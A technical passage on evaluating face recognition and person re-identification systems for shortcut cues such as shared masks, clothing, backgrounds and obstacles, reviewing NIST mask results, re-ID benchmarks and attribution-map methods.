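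### Do the extra false matches come from the mask?

The toy model of the previous section would produce such a jump in false matches, but so would a model that ignores the mask completely. The jump therefore does not prove that the algorithms were matching one mask with another.

Suppose an embedding consists of many independent numbers, each describing a different part of the face, and a mask sets some of them to zero without adding anything of its own. The cosines between strangers' embeddings scatter around zero. Masking one image removes terms from the sum of products but also shortens one embedding, and these effects cancel, so the spread of the scores stays the same. Masking both images removes the same terms but shortens both embeddings, so dividing by their lengths increases the spread. When half the numbers are gone from both, the spread grows by a factor of √2.

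That is enough to raise the FMR greatly at a strict threshold. If the scores follow a normal distribution, an FMR of 1 in 100,000 puts the threshold 4.26 standard deviations above the average. If both embeddings lose half their numbers, the standard deviation grows, so the same threshold is only 3.02 standard deviations above the average and the FMR is about 128 times as high. If they lose a quarter, it is about 11 times as high. Missing information could therefore account for the whole range that NIST reported, including the flat FMR with one mask. Real embeddings don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the calculation shows why a higher FMR with two masks isn't by itself evidence of a shortcut.

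Comparing pairs with matching masks to pairs with different masks distinguishes the two explanations, as in the previous section's test with blue and black masks. If the false match rate is clearly higher for two blue masks than for a blue mask and a black mask of the same outline, the model is using the colour.

Ngan and colleagues ran a version of this split. For many algorithms, they plotted one curve for pairs in which both images had wide, light blue masks and another for pairs in which the enrolled image had a round white mask and the new image a wide light blue one. The report's summary doesn't give separate figures for the two. The masks in the second group differ in shape as well as colour, and the round one leaves more of the cheeks visible, so we couldn't tell which difference caused a gap between the curves.

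### A separate template for the eye region

NIST's report also outlines a design that would avoid the problem. The system first checks whether a face is masked. It then computes an embedding (which NIST calls a template) of the region around the eyes and, if the face is uncovered, a second embedding of the full face. It compares the full-face embeddings when both images are uncovered and the eye-region embeddings otherwise.

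Under this design, the mask contributes little to the score because most of it lies outside the region that the system encodes. Pairs with one mask and pairs with two go through the same comparison, so their error rates should be similar. Ngan and colleagues found this pattern for idemia-006 and pensees-001, where both the FMR and the FNMR were about the same with one mask as with two. However, they tested all algorithms as black boxes, so outsiders can't tell from the results whether either one uses this design.

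The design can fail if the mask detector misses a patterned scarf, because the system then encodes the scarf as part of a full face. Testers should count the detector's mistakes and report error rates separately for the faces it got wrong. The eye region also contains less information than the whole face, and its scores have a different distribution, so the threshold for full faces won't give the same FMR for the eye region.

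### What is known about current algorithms

The 2020 figures are for software that is now six years old. Even within that year, some developers cut their error rates on masked faces by as much as a factor of ten, so the figures are a poor guide to how accurate a current product is when the face in the new image is masked.

There seems to be no newer test with masks on both images. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, a programme page last updated in March 2025, still lists the November 2020 study as its report on masks. The mask evaluation continued after that study and was renamed in July 2023. According to *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a page by Neurotechnology, one of the participating companies, the evaluation has 263 submissions and two scenarios: a masked new image against an unmasked enrolled one, and a baseline with no masks. Neither scenario has masks on both images. A later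 test of that condition may exist, but no published one on algorithms from 2025 or 2026 has been found.

Academic work has the same gap. *MoDE* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that fills in the covered part of a face several times with an image generator and then weighs the results. One of its tests searches for 1,000 digitally masked faces in a gallery of 4,000 ordinary photographs from a public collection. No gallery image has a mask, so the test can't show whether the method wrongly matches masked strangers to one another.

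So an operator whose users may wear masks at enrolment can't look up the relevant false match rate and has to measure it. This agrees with NIST's report, which makes the system's owner responsible for knowing the algorithm and recommends using images from the actual site with actual masks.

### Sunglasses, scarves, hats, hair and hands

NIST studied only masks and deliberately excluded eyewear. *A survey of face recognition techniques under occlusion* (Zeng, Veldhuis and Spreeuwers, 2020) lists many more things that cover faces, including sunglasses, scarves, hats, hair, hands and random objects. It also describes five common ways of testing, which range from using photographs of people in real sunglasses to pasting black rectangles or a picture of a baboon over the face. The tester does not deliberately cover the gallery image in any of the five. For a 2022 competition on occluded face recognition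 at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics, the organisers built the test set by drawing artificial occluders on photographs from an existing collection, so the results share the limits of digital occluders described below.

The four conditions carry over to all of these objects, but what counts as "the same occluder" changes.

**Sunglasses** hide the region that a system adapted to masks depends on most. They can also disrupt alignment, the step before the embedding, because many systems use the eyes to bring the face into a standard position. In the matching condition, strangers wear the same frames with the same tint, while in the other condition the frames keep their outline but change colour. Adding clear glasses of the same shape helps separate the effect of the frames from the effect of hiding the eyes. A system with an eye-region template also needs a test with sunglasses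 and a mask together, since it may have almost nothing left to compare and should probably refuse the image.

Scarves cover much the same area as masks but vary more in pattern and fold. People tend to wear the same one or two scarves all winter, so genuine pairs from one season will often share a scarf. The test should include genuine pairs with different scarves and impostor pairs with the same scarf, because otherwise a model could score well by recognising the scarf.

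**Hats** may fall partly outside the crop, and the shadow on the forehead and eyes can then harm matching more than the hat does. A digital hat without a shadow would not reproduce this effect. Comparing the scores of strangers in matching hats with those of strangers in different hats measures how much a shared hat adds to the score.

**Hair** is harder to test because a fringe over the eyebrows hides part of the face but is also a weak cue to who someone is. The tester can photograph each person once with the hair pinned back and once with it hanging over the face, and compare pairs of strangers whose fringes look alike with pairs whose fringes don't. Strangers with similar fringes may also resemble each other in age or sex, so the two groups of pairs should match on age and sex as far as possible. Wigs solve this problem because two strangers can wear the same one.

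**Hands** have no fixed shape, and a person's own hand matches their skin colour. In photographs of people covering their mouths, a model could therefore gain a little real information from the hand. If the tester pastes in pictures of hands instead, the hands should come from people who aren't in the test, and each hand should appear on many different faces.

### Digital or real occluders

A digital mask lets the tester compare the same photograph with and without a covering, in any colour and on millions of faces. A real mask requires two photographs, and the light, expression and head angle will differ between them. NIST could isolate the effect of mask colour only because it used digital masks.

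Digital masks can make a system look better than it is. Ngan and colleagues point out that a dark mask may cause a real camera to brighten the picture until the skin around the eyes is overexposed, and a white mask may do the reverse, but digital masks don't reproduce these effects. Their digital masks also followed the landmarks of each face, whereas real masks come in a few sizes and fit some people badly. The tailored outline may reveal something about the face beneath it, such as the width of the jaw, and so help genuine pairs to match. Aligning and cropping the photographs before drawing the masks can inflate the results further, because the software never has to find a masked face.

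Synthetic masks can also make a matcher look worse than it is. Every light blue mask in the NIST study was the same flat colour, with no folds, straps or texture. Two strangers in real surgical masks look less alike, so a model that encodes masks might produce fewer false matches in use than in the test. It is hard to guess whether synthetic masks make matchers look better or worse overall, which is the best argument for checking at least some results with real masks.

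*Masked Face Recognition* tested six combinations of enrolled and new images. Its 48 participants recorded themselves at home by webcam on three days, without a mask, with a mask in daylight and with a mask under electric light. The enrolled images came from the first day and the new ones from the other two. The combinations included an uncovered face against a real mask, two real masks, two digital masks, and a digital mask on the enrolled image against a real one on the new image. An operator who has only uncovered passport photographs can use the last combination by adding masks to them digitally and asking current users to wear real ones.

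The study's main limitation is its small size. Forty-eight people make only 1,128 pairs of strangers, and taking ten frames from each video doesn't add any people. By the rule of three, such a test can't support an FMR much below 0.3%, about 300 times the FMR at which NIST set its thresholds. Participants also chose their own masks, and some probably wore the same one each day, which would give genuine pairs a cue that impostor pairs lacked.

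Photographs from the web show more people but give the tester less control. *Masked Face Recognition Challenge* (2021) assembled 3,211 pictures of 862 celebrities in real masks and compared algorithms by their FNMR at a fixed FMR. That gives about five million pairs of masked pictures of different people, easily enough for the condition in which both images are covered. But two masked pictures of one celebrity may well come from the same event, with the same mask and lighting, so a tester should remove such pairs or count them separately.

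It is still uncertain whether tests with digital masks give the same results as tests with real ones. *Masked Face Recognition for Secure Authentication* (2020) found similar performance on a simulated and a real test set and took this as support for using simulated masks. But the real set had fewer than 300 photographs of 53 people, which is enough to compare overall accuracy but too few to compare rates of rare false matches.

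Testers should start with digital masks to find the colours and positions that cause trouble, then focus on those in the real-mask test, where effort is limited. The real test should also include some patterned masks. NIST received a suggestion that a person who always wears the same patterned mask would be easier to identify, but it declined to encourage algorithms that use this. An algorithm may still learn to do so, and a test with only plain masks would not detect it.

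### Why average accuracy hides the effect

Many papers report a single accuracy figure, the share of all pairs that the system classified correctly. The figures below are invented but follow the pattern NIST found. They are for a system with its threshold set to give an FMR of 0.1% on uncovered faces. Accuracy is calculated for equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs.

| Condition | FNMR | FMR | Accuracy |
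| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither covered | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.70% |
| One covered | 10% | 0.08% | 94.96% |
| Both covered | 6% | 3% | 95.50% |

The FMR is almost 40 times as high with two masks as with one, yet accuracy is also higher because the system rejects fewer genuine pairs. The average accuracy over the three conditions is 96.72%. If the FMR with two masks had stayed at 0.1%, the average would have been 97.20%. The thirtyfold rise from 0.1% therefore lowers the average by less than half a percentage point, a difference a reader could easily attribute to chance.

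In this example, accuracy is lowest when only one of the two images is masked. *Masked Face Recognition for Secure Authentication* found the same pattern in real networks, with the lowest accuracy when the enrolled face was uncovered and the new one had an N95 mask. It adds that holding the false match rate below 0.1% would give a better measure than accuracy.

A single FMR for all pairs can hide a much higher rate for pairs in which both faces are masked. Suppose the FMR is 0.1% for those pairs and 0.001% for the rest, and that masked pairs make up 2% of the total. The combined FMR is then about 0.003%, only a threefold rise, even though two strangers in masks are a hundred times as likely to match as they would be without them.

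Some tests also reset the threshold for the images being tested. Fan and colleagues, for example, report verification accuracy at the equal error rate threshold, where the FMR and FNMR are equal for the tested pairs. If masks raise the scores for pairs of strangers, that threshold rises too, so the reported accuracy is for a system already adjusted to masked faces, whereas a deployed gate or phone keeps the threshold it had before anyone put on a mask.

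## Testing person re-identification by removing and changing cues

A face matcher receives little more than a face, but a re-ID model also receives the person's clothes, bag and build, the background, and anything in front of them. Any of these can lead to a correct match. To find out which ones do, a tester removes or changes one cue at a time, repeats the search with the same queries, and compares the results with those for the unedited images.

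| Test | Result that points to a shortcut | Innocent explanation to exclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hide the face | Accuracy hardly falls, although the faces were clear enough to recognise | The software missed many faces, or body shape is doing the work |
| Keep only the face | Results are close to guessing where a face matcher does well | The network never saw a face that fills the whole image |
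| Replace the background | Accuracy falls, and the wrong matches share the new background | The cut-out removed part of the body or left a visible edge |
| Change the clothes | Accuracy falls, and the wrong matches wear similar clothes | The day, the camera or the hairstyle changed too |
| Add the same obstacle to different people | Strangers behind that obstacle rank above the right person | The obstacle hides the features that tell these people apart |

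If accuracy falls sharply when backgrounds or clothes are removed or changed, the model may be relying on shortcuts. A face is an identity cue, so a model should lose some accuracy when clear faces are removed. If it doesn't, it is matching people by something else, which may be body shape but is often clothing.

Every edit also leaves traces, so each test needs a control edit that keeps the cue in place. In the background test, the tester can cut each person out and paste them back onto their original background. In the face test, the tester can cover a patch of wall with a box the same size as the one used to hide the face. If the control lowers accuracy as much as the real edit does, the model is reacting to the editing.

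### Hiding the face

Metz, Hill and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough face test so far in *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification*. They trained four networks on 1,966,895 images of 4,788 people from nine datasets. BIDDS and Swin-BIDDS are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. LCRIM and NLCRIM are convolutional networks, and LCRIM also learned to predict verbal descriptions of people's build, such as "broad shoulders" or "long legs".

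The test used PRCC and HumanID, two collections in which people change their clothes. The software ran a face detector on every image and drew a black box over each detected face. Images without a detected face stayed unchanged.

Accuracy fell on most measures for all four networks on both collections, except for BIDDS on PRCC, where only the mean average precision (mAP) fell. The losses were larger on HumanID, which was already harder with unedited images. On those images, the networks' mAP ranged from 0.13 to 0.23 on HumanID and from 0.42 to 0.70 on PRCC. The two transformers were more accurate than the other two networks and lost less accuracy.

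Rank-1 and mAP fell more than rank-20 and the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which are less strict measures. Rank-20 is the share of queries with a correct image among the top 20. AUC is the probability that a random genuine pair scores higher than a random impostor pair. So without the face, the networks could usually still narrow the search to a group of similar people but were worse at picking the right one.

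The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. Faces that the detector missed stayed visible, so the test may understate how much the face contributes. The black boxes may make it overstate that contribution, because they add an obstacle that looks the same on everyone. They also appear mainly on people facing the camera, so two strangers with boxes share both a black patch and a viewpoint. Repeating the test with blurred faces, or with boxes over the background, would show how much of the loss comes from the box.

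### Why blurring faces seemed to cost so little

Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues (2020) had earlier come to nearly the opposite conclusion in *How important are faces for person re-identification?*. They blurred the faces in five re-ID datasets and tested six models. Average mAP fell from 58.07% to 56.68%, and average rank-1 from 66.69% to 65.45%. After retraining on blurred images, the models recovered to 57.44% mAP and 66.25% rank-1. Dietlmeier and colleagues concluded that dataset makers can blur faces to protect people's privacy without much harm to re-ID research.

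Metz and colleagues say that five of the study's six datasets (the study itself lists only five) had no clothing changes, so clothing may have made up for the missing faces. If Anna wears the same red jacket in the query and gallery images, the jacket still distinguishes her from other people when her face is hidden. The recovery after retraining is consistent with this explanation, because a network trained without clear faces can learn to rely more on other cues.

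Blurring also removed less facial information than the number of images suggests. In VIPeR, one of the five datasets, the images measure 128 by 48 pixels. Even at a very permissive setting, the detector found faces in only 42% of the images from one camera and 8% from the other. In three of the other datasets, it missed about one face in ten, and those faces stayed sharp.

The two studies differ in more than the clothes in their test images. About 59% of the training images that Metz and colleagues used came from datasets with clothing changes, so their networks gained less from relying on clothing during training. Metz and colleagues also used black boxes, while Dietlmeier and colleagues used blur. Clothing is a convincing explanation for the different results, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

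A cleaner test would use one network and one group of people, and vary both whether the face is hidden and whether the clothes have changed. If hiding the face lowers rank-1 accuracy by one point when the clothes are the same and by fifteen points when they are different, then the network was using clothing in place of the hidden face.

### Keeping only the face

Metz and colleagues also ran the reverse test, giving the same four body networks only cropped faces. For comparison, they tested a dedicated face network built on ArcFace on the same crops. All five networks had low rank-1 scores on the small, low-quality faces from PRCC and HumanID. The body networks still did better than expected, and on PRCC, BIDDS had a higher AUC than the face network.

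They then used 9,164 better photographs of 1,680 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard face collection. BIDDS and Swin-BIDDS again beat the face network on AUC, but all four body networks were much worse at retrieving the right person. A good AUC doesn't guarantee good retrieval. With an AUC of 0.98, a stranger outscores the right person only 2% of the time, but in a gallery of 1,680 people, about 34 strangers still rank ahead of the right person on average.

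The body networks had therefore learned something about faces without being specifically trained to do so, and the networks that used faces best also performed best when faces were unavailable.

This test needs the face network because, without it, a tester who sees a body network fail on cropped faces can't tell whether the body network doesn't use faces or the crops are too poor for any system. The crops also contain some hair and background, so a good result doesn't prove that the network recognises faces. Comparing people with similar hair would help to show whether it relies on the face or the hair.

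### When the whole head is hidden

A box over the face leaves the hair, the ears and the outline of the head visible. A stricter test covers the entire head, which is closer to how people hide heads in photographs before sharing them. The patch should have the same size and shape for everyone, because one that follows the outline of the hair reveals the hairstyle.

A test should score matches within one occasion separately from matches between occasions. In ten photographs from one wedding, each guest wears one outfit, so a model can match a guest across all of them by clothing alone. Such matches matter for privacy, because anyone who knows who wore the green dress can identify her in every picture. But they are little evidence that the model would recognise her the following week in different clothes.

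DeepChange is a large surveillance dataset in which people's clothing and hairstyles change. Metz and colleagues left it out of their face tests because the detector found no face in about 97% of its images. On these images, Swin-BIDDS reached an AUC of 0.92 and an mAP of 0.43, while LCRIM reached 0.72 and 0.11. A strong network can therefore recognise many people whose faces are too small or turned too far away to detect. But their heads were still in the picture, and some of the training images came from DeepChange, so recognising people with hidden heads in unfamiliar photographs would probably be harder.

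### Replacing the background

The simplest background test removes everything except the person. Chasmai and Banerjee (2022) ran this test on three trained models in a student project, *Person Re-Identification*. The mAP of AlignedReID fell from 98.5% to 69.8% and that of LA-Transformer from 95.1% to 75.2%, while the weaker Centroids-ReID fell only from 68.4% to 64.8%. They concluded that the models were overfitting somewhat to the background.

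The evidence is weak. Nearly all the reported rank-1 scores for these models are multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the test had only 28 queries. AlignedReID's fall from 100% to 78.6% would then mean that six more queries failed. For LA-Transformer with masked backgrounds, the paper gives a rank-1 score of 89.3% and a rank-5 score of 82.1%, which is impossible because every success at rank 1 is also a success at rank 5.

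Chasmai and Banerjee also give the main explanations that don't involve shortcut reliance. A hard cut-out disturbs the structure of the image, and a faulty one removes parts of the body or leaves parts of the background. A network trained on street scenes has also had no training images of people against a black background.

Swapping backgrounds avoids most of these problems. The tester cuts out every person once and repeats the earlier two-run mask test, replacing the blue and black masks with two ordinary scenes, such as a brick wall and a glass door. The cut-outs have the same kind of edges and the same errors in both runs, so a lower score in the second run, when the strangers share the query's scene, comes from the background.

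### Changing the clothes

Editing clothes convincingly is difficult, so most tests use photographs of people who actually changed outfits. *Learning Instance-Adaptive Low-Rank Orthogonal Subspaces for Clothes-Changing Person Re-Identification* (2026) gives the sizes of the usual datasets. PRCC has 33,698 images of 221 people in two outfits each, and LTCC has 17,138 images of 152 people with an average of five outfits each.

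Papers report up to three kinds of score on datasets where people change clothes. In the same-clothes setting, the correct gallery images show the person in the same outfit as the query image. In the changed-clothes setting, only images of the person in a different outfit count as correct. In the general setting, both kinds of image count. For PRCC, two cameras recorded people in the same clothes, and a third recorded them in different clothes on another day. *MINER* (2026) therefore tests changed clothes by matching images from the first camera against images from the third.

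A general score can hide a failure to recognize people who have changed clothes, because one image of the person in the same outfit is enough for success at rank 1. The subspaces paper reports same-clothes and changed-clothes results on PRCC, but changed-clothes and general results on LTCC. The higher scores, same-clothes on PRCC and general on LTCC, therefore measure different things.

| Model | Dataset | Rank-1 | mAP |
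| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReID-R | Market-1501, same clothes | 96.5% | 92.5% |
| ReID-R | PRCC, changed clothes | not given here | 46.2% |
| QA-ReID baseline, images only | PRCC | 55.0% | 52.0% |
| QA-ReID baseline, images only | LTCC | 34.0% | 16.5% |
| The same with a map of body parts | PRCC | 58.2% | 55.3% |
| The same with a map of body parts | LTCC | 37.5% | 18.2% |

*Thinking Before Matching* proposes ReID-R, whose mAP on PRCC is half that on Market-1501. The other rows come from *QA-ReID* (2026), which doesn't label the setting for its component tests, though scores this low suggest changed clothes. ReID-R's drop can't all be attributed to clothing, because the two datasets also differ in people and cameras. A comparison within PRCC is better, but the third camera's images were taken on a different day as well as in different clothes. Counting how many wrong matches show people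 in similar clothes helps separate these causes.

Comparisons between published methods need the same care. On PRCC with changed clothes, *MSP-ReID* (2026) reports a rank-1 gain of about ten points over CAL, an established method for suppressing clothing cues. But in *Not All Starting Points Are Equal*, Metz, Hill and O'Toole (2025) gave 18 pre-trained networks identical further training, without any PRCC images. The networks' rank-1 scores on PRCC ranged from about 30% to 60%, and two with the same architecture but different pre-training differed by 19 points. A ten-point gain is therefore good evidence for a method only if the compared models started from the same weights.

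A high changed-clothes score isn't enough either. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* notes that models trained to ignore clothing often do worse when people haven't changed, and that an operator searching for a suspect often can't know whether the suspect has changed. A buyer should therefore ask for changed-clothes and same-clothes scores from the same model and weights, since a supplier could otherwise take each score from a different model.

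### The jersey study

A study of basketball players comes closer to changing only the clothes. In *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,583 clips of 120 professional players shooting free throws. Every player performs the same action, and the researchers used software to remove the background. They trained video networks on three versions of each clip: the player's full appearance, a plain silhouette, and a moving skeleton of the joints.

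In the standard test, players wore the same jerseys in the training and test clips. In the harder test, each player wore different jerseys in the two sets. The table gives the results for MViTv2, one of the networks.

| Input | Correct name, familiar jerseys | Correct name, new jerseys | Rank-1, new jerseys | mAP, new jerseys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full appearance | 98.60% | 5.31% | 84.90% | 57.63% |
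| Silhouette | 98.39% | 89.07% | 92.64% | 86.12% |
| Skeleton | 97.84% | 93.95% | 96.32% | 92.08% |

With the full picture, the network identified almost every player in a familiar jersey but almost none in a new one. A second network, VideoMAEV2, was right only 1.34% of the time, compared with 0.83% for guessing. The players' faces and movements were still visible, so the networks had learned to rely on jerseys even though better cues were available. Lighting and cameras also differ between games, but accuracy fell far less with silhouettes made from the same clips. Lighting is therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop, although silhouettes also remove much of its effect.

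Shuffling the frames gave a similar result. When Lei and colleagues trained and tested VideoMAEV2 on clips with the frames in random order, its accuracy fell only from 98.04% to 96.93% with full appearance, but from 95.46% to 43.78% with silhouettes. The full-appearance network evidently relied little on the order of a player's movements.

The rank-1 score of 84.90% is much higher than the naming accuracy of 5.31%, probably because the retrieval test doesn't always require matching a player across different jerseys. To name a player in a new jersey, the network has to recognize someone it saw in a different jersey during training. In the retrieval test, the query and the gallery both come from the test clips, so a player can be wearing the same new jersey in both. One such clip at the top of the list is enough for rank-1. The mAP also depends on the player's remaining clips, and it fell from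 98.46% to 57.63%.

Lei and colleagues also looked at which clips the networks judged most similar. With full appearance, the five nearest clips often showed jerseys of a similar colour or texture. With silhouettes, the nearest clips looked more varied. They give examples but no count, and some of the similar jerseys will belong to the right player. The share of wrong results that show a teammate would be more useful. With 120 players from 30 teams, a player has about three teammates among the other 119, so a network that ignored jerseys should return a teammate in roughly 2.5% of its mistakes, provided teammates don't otherwise look alike.

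### A good rank-1 score that hides a failure

The following example, with invented figures, shows how such a gap arises. A shopping centre tests a re-ID model with 200 queries. For each query, the gallery contains four images of the right person: one from the same day and three from later days in other clothes. Clothing accounts for 70% of the squared length of the model's embeddings and identity for 30%, so the similarity score is

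0.3 × identity similarity + 0.7 × clothing similarity

For a query showing Anna in her red jacket, three of the gallery images score as follows.

| Gallery image | Identity similarity | Clothing similarity | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna, same day | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Beth in a similar jacket | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.59 |
| Anna, another day | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.34 |

Anna's image from the same day ranks first, so the query counts as a success at rank 1. Her other three images rank 12th, 25th and 40th, below many images of people in red. The first sign of a problem is the low average precision of (1 + 2/12 + 3/25 + 4/40)/4, or 0.35.

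For the changed-clothes test, the tester removes Anna's image from the same day. An image of Beth now ranks first, and Anna's three remaining images move up to positions 11, 24 and 39. The average precision falls to (1/11 + 2/24 + 3/39)/3, or 0.08.

Suppose that 192 of 200 queries (96%) succeed at rank 1 in the original test, but only 70 (35%) do in the changed-clothes test. Poorer light on the later days might explain some of the drop, but clothing is very probably responsible, because 104 of the 130 wrong top results (80%) show someone dressed like the person in the query, while only 10% of the people in the gallery are dressed that way.

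### Adding the same obstacle to different people

Obstacles, including those a pedestrian brings along, cause a similar problem. In an example from *Thinking Before Matching* with severe changes of light, a baseline model's top result was the dark outline of a different person riding a bicycle. *Part Representation Learning with Teacher-Student Decoder for Occluded Person Re-Identification* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives another example in which similar obstacles distort the ranking.

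Single examples can't show how often this happens, so the tester repeats the two-run test with a parked car in place of the mask. The tester pastes the car in front of everyone at the same height, covering the same part of the body, and changes only its colour. If rank-1 accuracy is 88% when the correct image has a car of the query's colour and 52% when the strangers' images do, the car's colour accounts for the 36-point difference.

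The tester should also repeat the test by running the detector after pasting in the obstacle, because the detector may draw a shorter box around the visible part of the body, which would misalign the image. The test with the original boxes measures the effect of the obstacle's appearance. The repeat adds the effect of misalignment, which the operator will also face in use.

To test occlusion by another pedestrian, the tester pastes the same passer-by in front of several people and adds clear photographs of that passer-by to the gallery. If these photographs rank first, the model has matched the passer-by in the bounding box instead of the person behind them.

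### What the occluded re-ID benchmarks measure

The three standard benchmarks don't include a test like this. They match covered or partial queries against galleries that consist mostly or entirely of uncovered images. The first three rows below use figures from Peng and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Queries | Gallery | Can the query and a stranger share an obstacle? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occluded-Duke | 2,210, all covered | 17,661, about 10% covered | Yes, but there is no separate score for it |
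| Occluded-REID | 1,000, all covered | 1,000 full-body images | No |
| Partial-REID | 300, cropped to the visible part | 300 full-body images | No, the cropping removes the obstacle |
| Re-Occluded-Duke | 2,538, all uncovered | 18,001, covered and uncovered | No |

A high score on Occluded-REID therefore shows that a model can match a covered person with a clear photograph of them. It doesn't show how the model handles two strangers behind the same car, because no gallery image shows a person hidden by a car. Partial-REID mainly tests how models handle missing information and misalignment. In Occluded-Duke, about 1,770 gallery images are covered, so shared obstacles can cause errors, but the overall average doesn't separate these errors from others. None of the three datasets includes clothing changes or searches for someone who isn't in the gallery.

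Gao and colleagues criticise Occluded-Duke for a different reason. They argue that when every query is covered, a model can gain a lot by suppressing the obstacle, and the score doesn't adequately measure how it handles missing body parts. They reorganised the data into Re-Occluded-Duke, labelling images by hand as uncovered, covered by an object or covered by another pedestrian. The 2,538 queries are uncovered images of 517 people, with at most five per person. The main score counts only covered images as correct matches and skips any uncovered image of the right person.

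Skipping uncovered images of the right person makes a large difference to the scores. Suppose the results for one query are, in order, an uncovered image of the right person, a stranger, and a covered image of the right person. The usual scoring counts this as a success at rank 1 and gives an average precision of (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. If the uncovered image is skipped, the stranger ranks first, so the query fails at rank 1 and the average precision falls to 0.50.

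The new scoring also changes how the models rank. FED, the feature erasing and diffusion network of Wang and colleagues, beats a plain vision transformer on Occluded-Duke but not on Re-Occluded-Duke.

| Model | Occluded-Duke rank-1 | Occluded-Duke mAP | Re-Occluded-Duke rank-1 | Re-Occluded-Duke mAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain vision transformer | 61.5% | 53.5% | 67.1% | 52.5% |
| FED | 68.1% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 47.4% |
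| Teacher-student decoder | 70.6% | 57.3% | 71.4% | 58.7% |

Gao and colleagues attribute this to FED's design, which handles noise from obstacles but not misalignment, though they didn't test that explanation separately. They developed both the decoder in the last row and the benchmark, so it would be good for other groups to confirm the decoder's lead. FED's reversal doesn't depend on that lead, and it shows that a model can improve on covered queries while getting worse at finding covered people.

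The decoder's rank-1 score is 68.0% for people hidden behind objects and 61.9% for people hidden behind other pedestrians, while the plain transformer scores 60.8% and 60.1%. Most of the decoder's gain is on objects because it learns from software that labels body parts. This fits the finding of Wang and colleagues that such software has trouble with crops containing several people.

In Re-Occluded-Duke, obstacles still appear only in the gallery image of each pair, never in the query. To test the effect of shared obstacles, testers could combine the occluded queries from Occluded-Duke with the new labels, record which obstacle each image shows, and count the wrong top results that share the query's obstacle.

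Another problem with both Duke benchmarks is that they derive from DukeMTMC, a collection of footage from the Duke University campus that the university withdrew in 2019. Dietlmeier and colleagues still tested on one version in 2020, and Gao and colleagues published their new labels in 2023. Readers will need the Duke scores to compare published methods, but an organisation shouldn't build its own acceptance test on footage that the owner has withdrawn. Occluded-REID, which Ning and colleagues trace to Sun Yat-sen University, is a separate collection, but its gallery images are unobstructed, so the tester still has to add the shared obstacles.

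## Reading attribution maps without being misled

Changing a cue and repeating the search shows whether the cue affects the result, but the tester first has to guess which cue to change. An attribution map, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to a model's decision, can help with that guess. Software usually displays the map as a coloured overlay on the photograph. If the brightest area in a rejected traveller's photograph is the mask, that alone doesn't show that the network encoded the mask, partly because of how the software calculates the map.

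### How to make a map for two faces

Researchers developed most attribution methods for classifiers, which give each category a score. A face matcher instead scores the similarity of a pair of faces, so the map has to explain that score. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2024) therefore calls for two kinds of map. For a match, the map should show which regions the model treats as similar, and for a non-match, it should show which regions the model treats as dissimilar.

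CorrRISE works by covering parts of the face, without access to the model's internals. It places ten black squares of 30 by 30 pixels at random on one 112-by-112-pixel face, hiding roughly half of it, and scores the covered face against the other, unedited face. It does this for 1,000 random patterns, then correlates the scores with whether each pixel was visible. If the score averages 0.62 when a pixel on the nose is visible and 0.55 when it is hidden, the correlation is positive and the pixel counts as similar. If hiding a pixel on a pair of sunglasses raises the average score, the pixel counts as dissimilar. CorrRISE never covers both faces at once, because a system may match two strangers when both are masked.

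Gradient-based methods calculate how much the score would change if the input changed very slightly. Grad-CAM takes the grids of values in a late layer of the network, weights each grid by how strongly it affects the score, adds them up and stretches the result over the photograph. Lu and colleagues adapted it to pairs of images by starting from the similarity score. Grad-CAM maps are coarse. As Borsukiewicz and colleagues point out, a late layer with a 3 by 3 grid gives only nine values for the whole image, so a bright patch centred on the nose can easily spill onto a mask.

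*Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* (Huber, Luu and colleagues, 2023) introduced xSSAB, a method that gives finer maps. It scales both embeddings to length 1, so that their cosine is a sum of products, one for each number in the embedding. It then divides the threshold equally among the products and compares each product with its share. Products that reach their share are arguments for a match, and the rest are arguments against. The method traces the two groups back to the pixels separately, ignoring whether a change to a pixel would raise or lower the argument, and subtracts the map of arguments against from the map of arguments for.

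The example of Anna's red jacket shows how such a map can mislead. Her enrolment photograph gives (2, 2, 1, 4), where the last number responds to the jacket, and her photograph without it gives (2, 1, 2, 0). After scaling, the products are 0.27, 0.13, 0.13 and 0. With a threshold of 0.6, each number's share is 0.15, so the jacket number and two of the three identity numbers fall below their share and count against a match. Without the jacket number, the products would be 0.44, 0.22 and 0.22, each share would be 0.2, and all three would count towards a match. The jacket alone causes the rejection, but the map would probably show parts of Anna's face as evidence against a match too.

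### How far the methods agree

Huber and colleagues tested maps on photographs they had altered, so that they knew which pixels caused the errors. They pasted 27 small patches from a stranger's face into one photograph of each genuine pair, which raised ArcFace's false non-match rate (FNMR) from 0.5% to 60.6%. Then they restored the original pixels in steps of 5%, starting with those the map ranked as most responsible for the non-match. If a map ranks the patched pixels highest, the errors fall quickly and the area under the error curve is small. The area was 17.0 for pixels restored in random order, 12.6 for xSSAB and between 5.3 and 7.8 for three versions of xFace, which slides squares across the face. xFace took about 12 seconds per map, compared with 0.24 seconds for xSSAB.

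Lu and colleagues used a different test and got a different ranking. They covered the most important pixels first and measured how fast accuracy fell. The score is again an area, and lower is better. For maps of similar regions on a standard face collection, CorrRISE scored 23.4, xSSAB scored 27.0, and Grad-CAM, the worst of nine methods, scored 50.0. For maps of dissimilar regions, xSSAB scored 48.1, far better than xFace (75.6) and CorrRISE (79.6). Each team was also testing its own method, so neither ranking is enough to establish which method is best.

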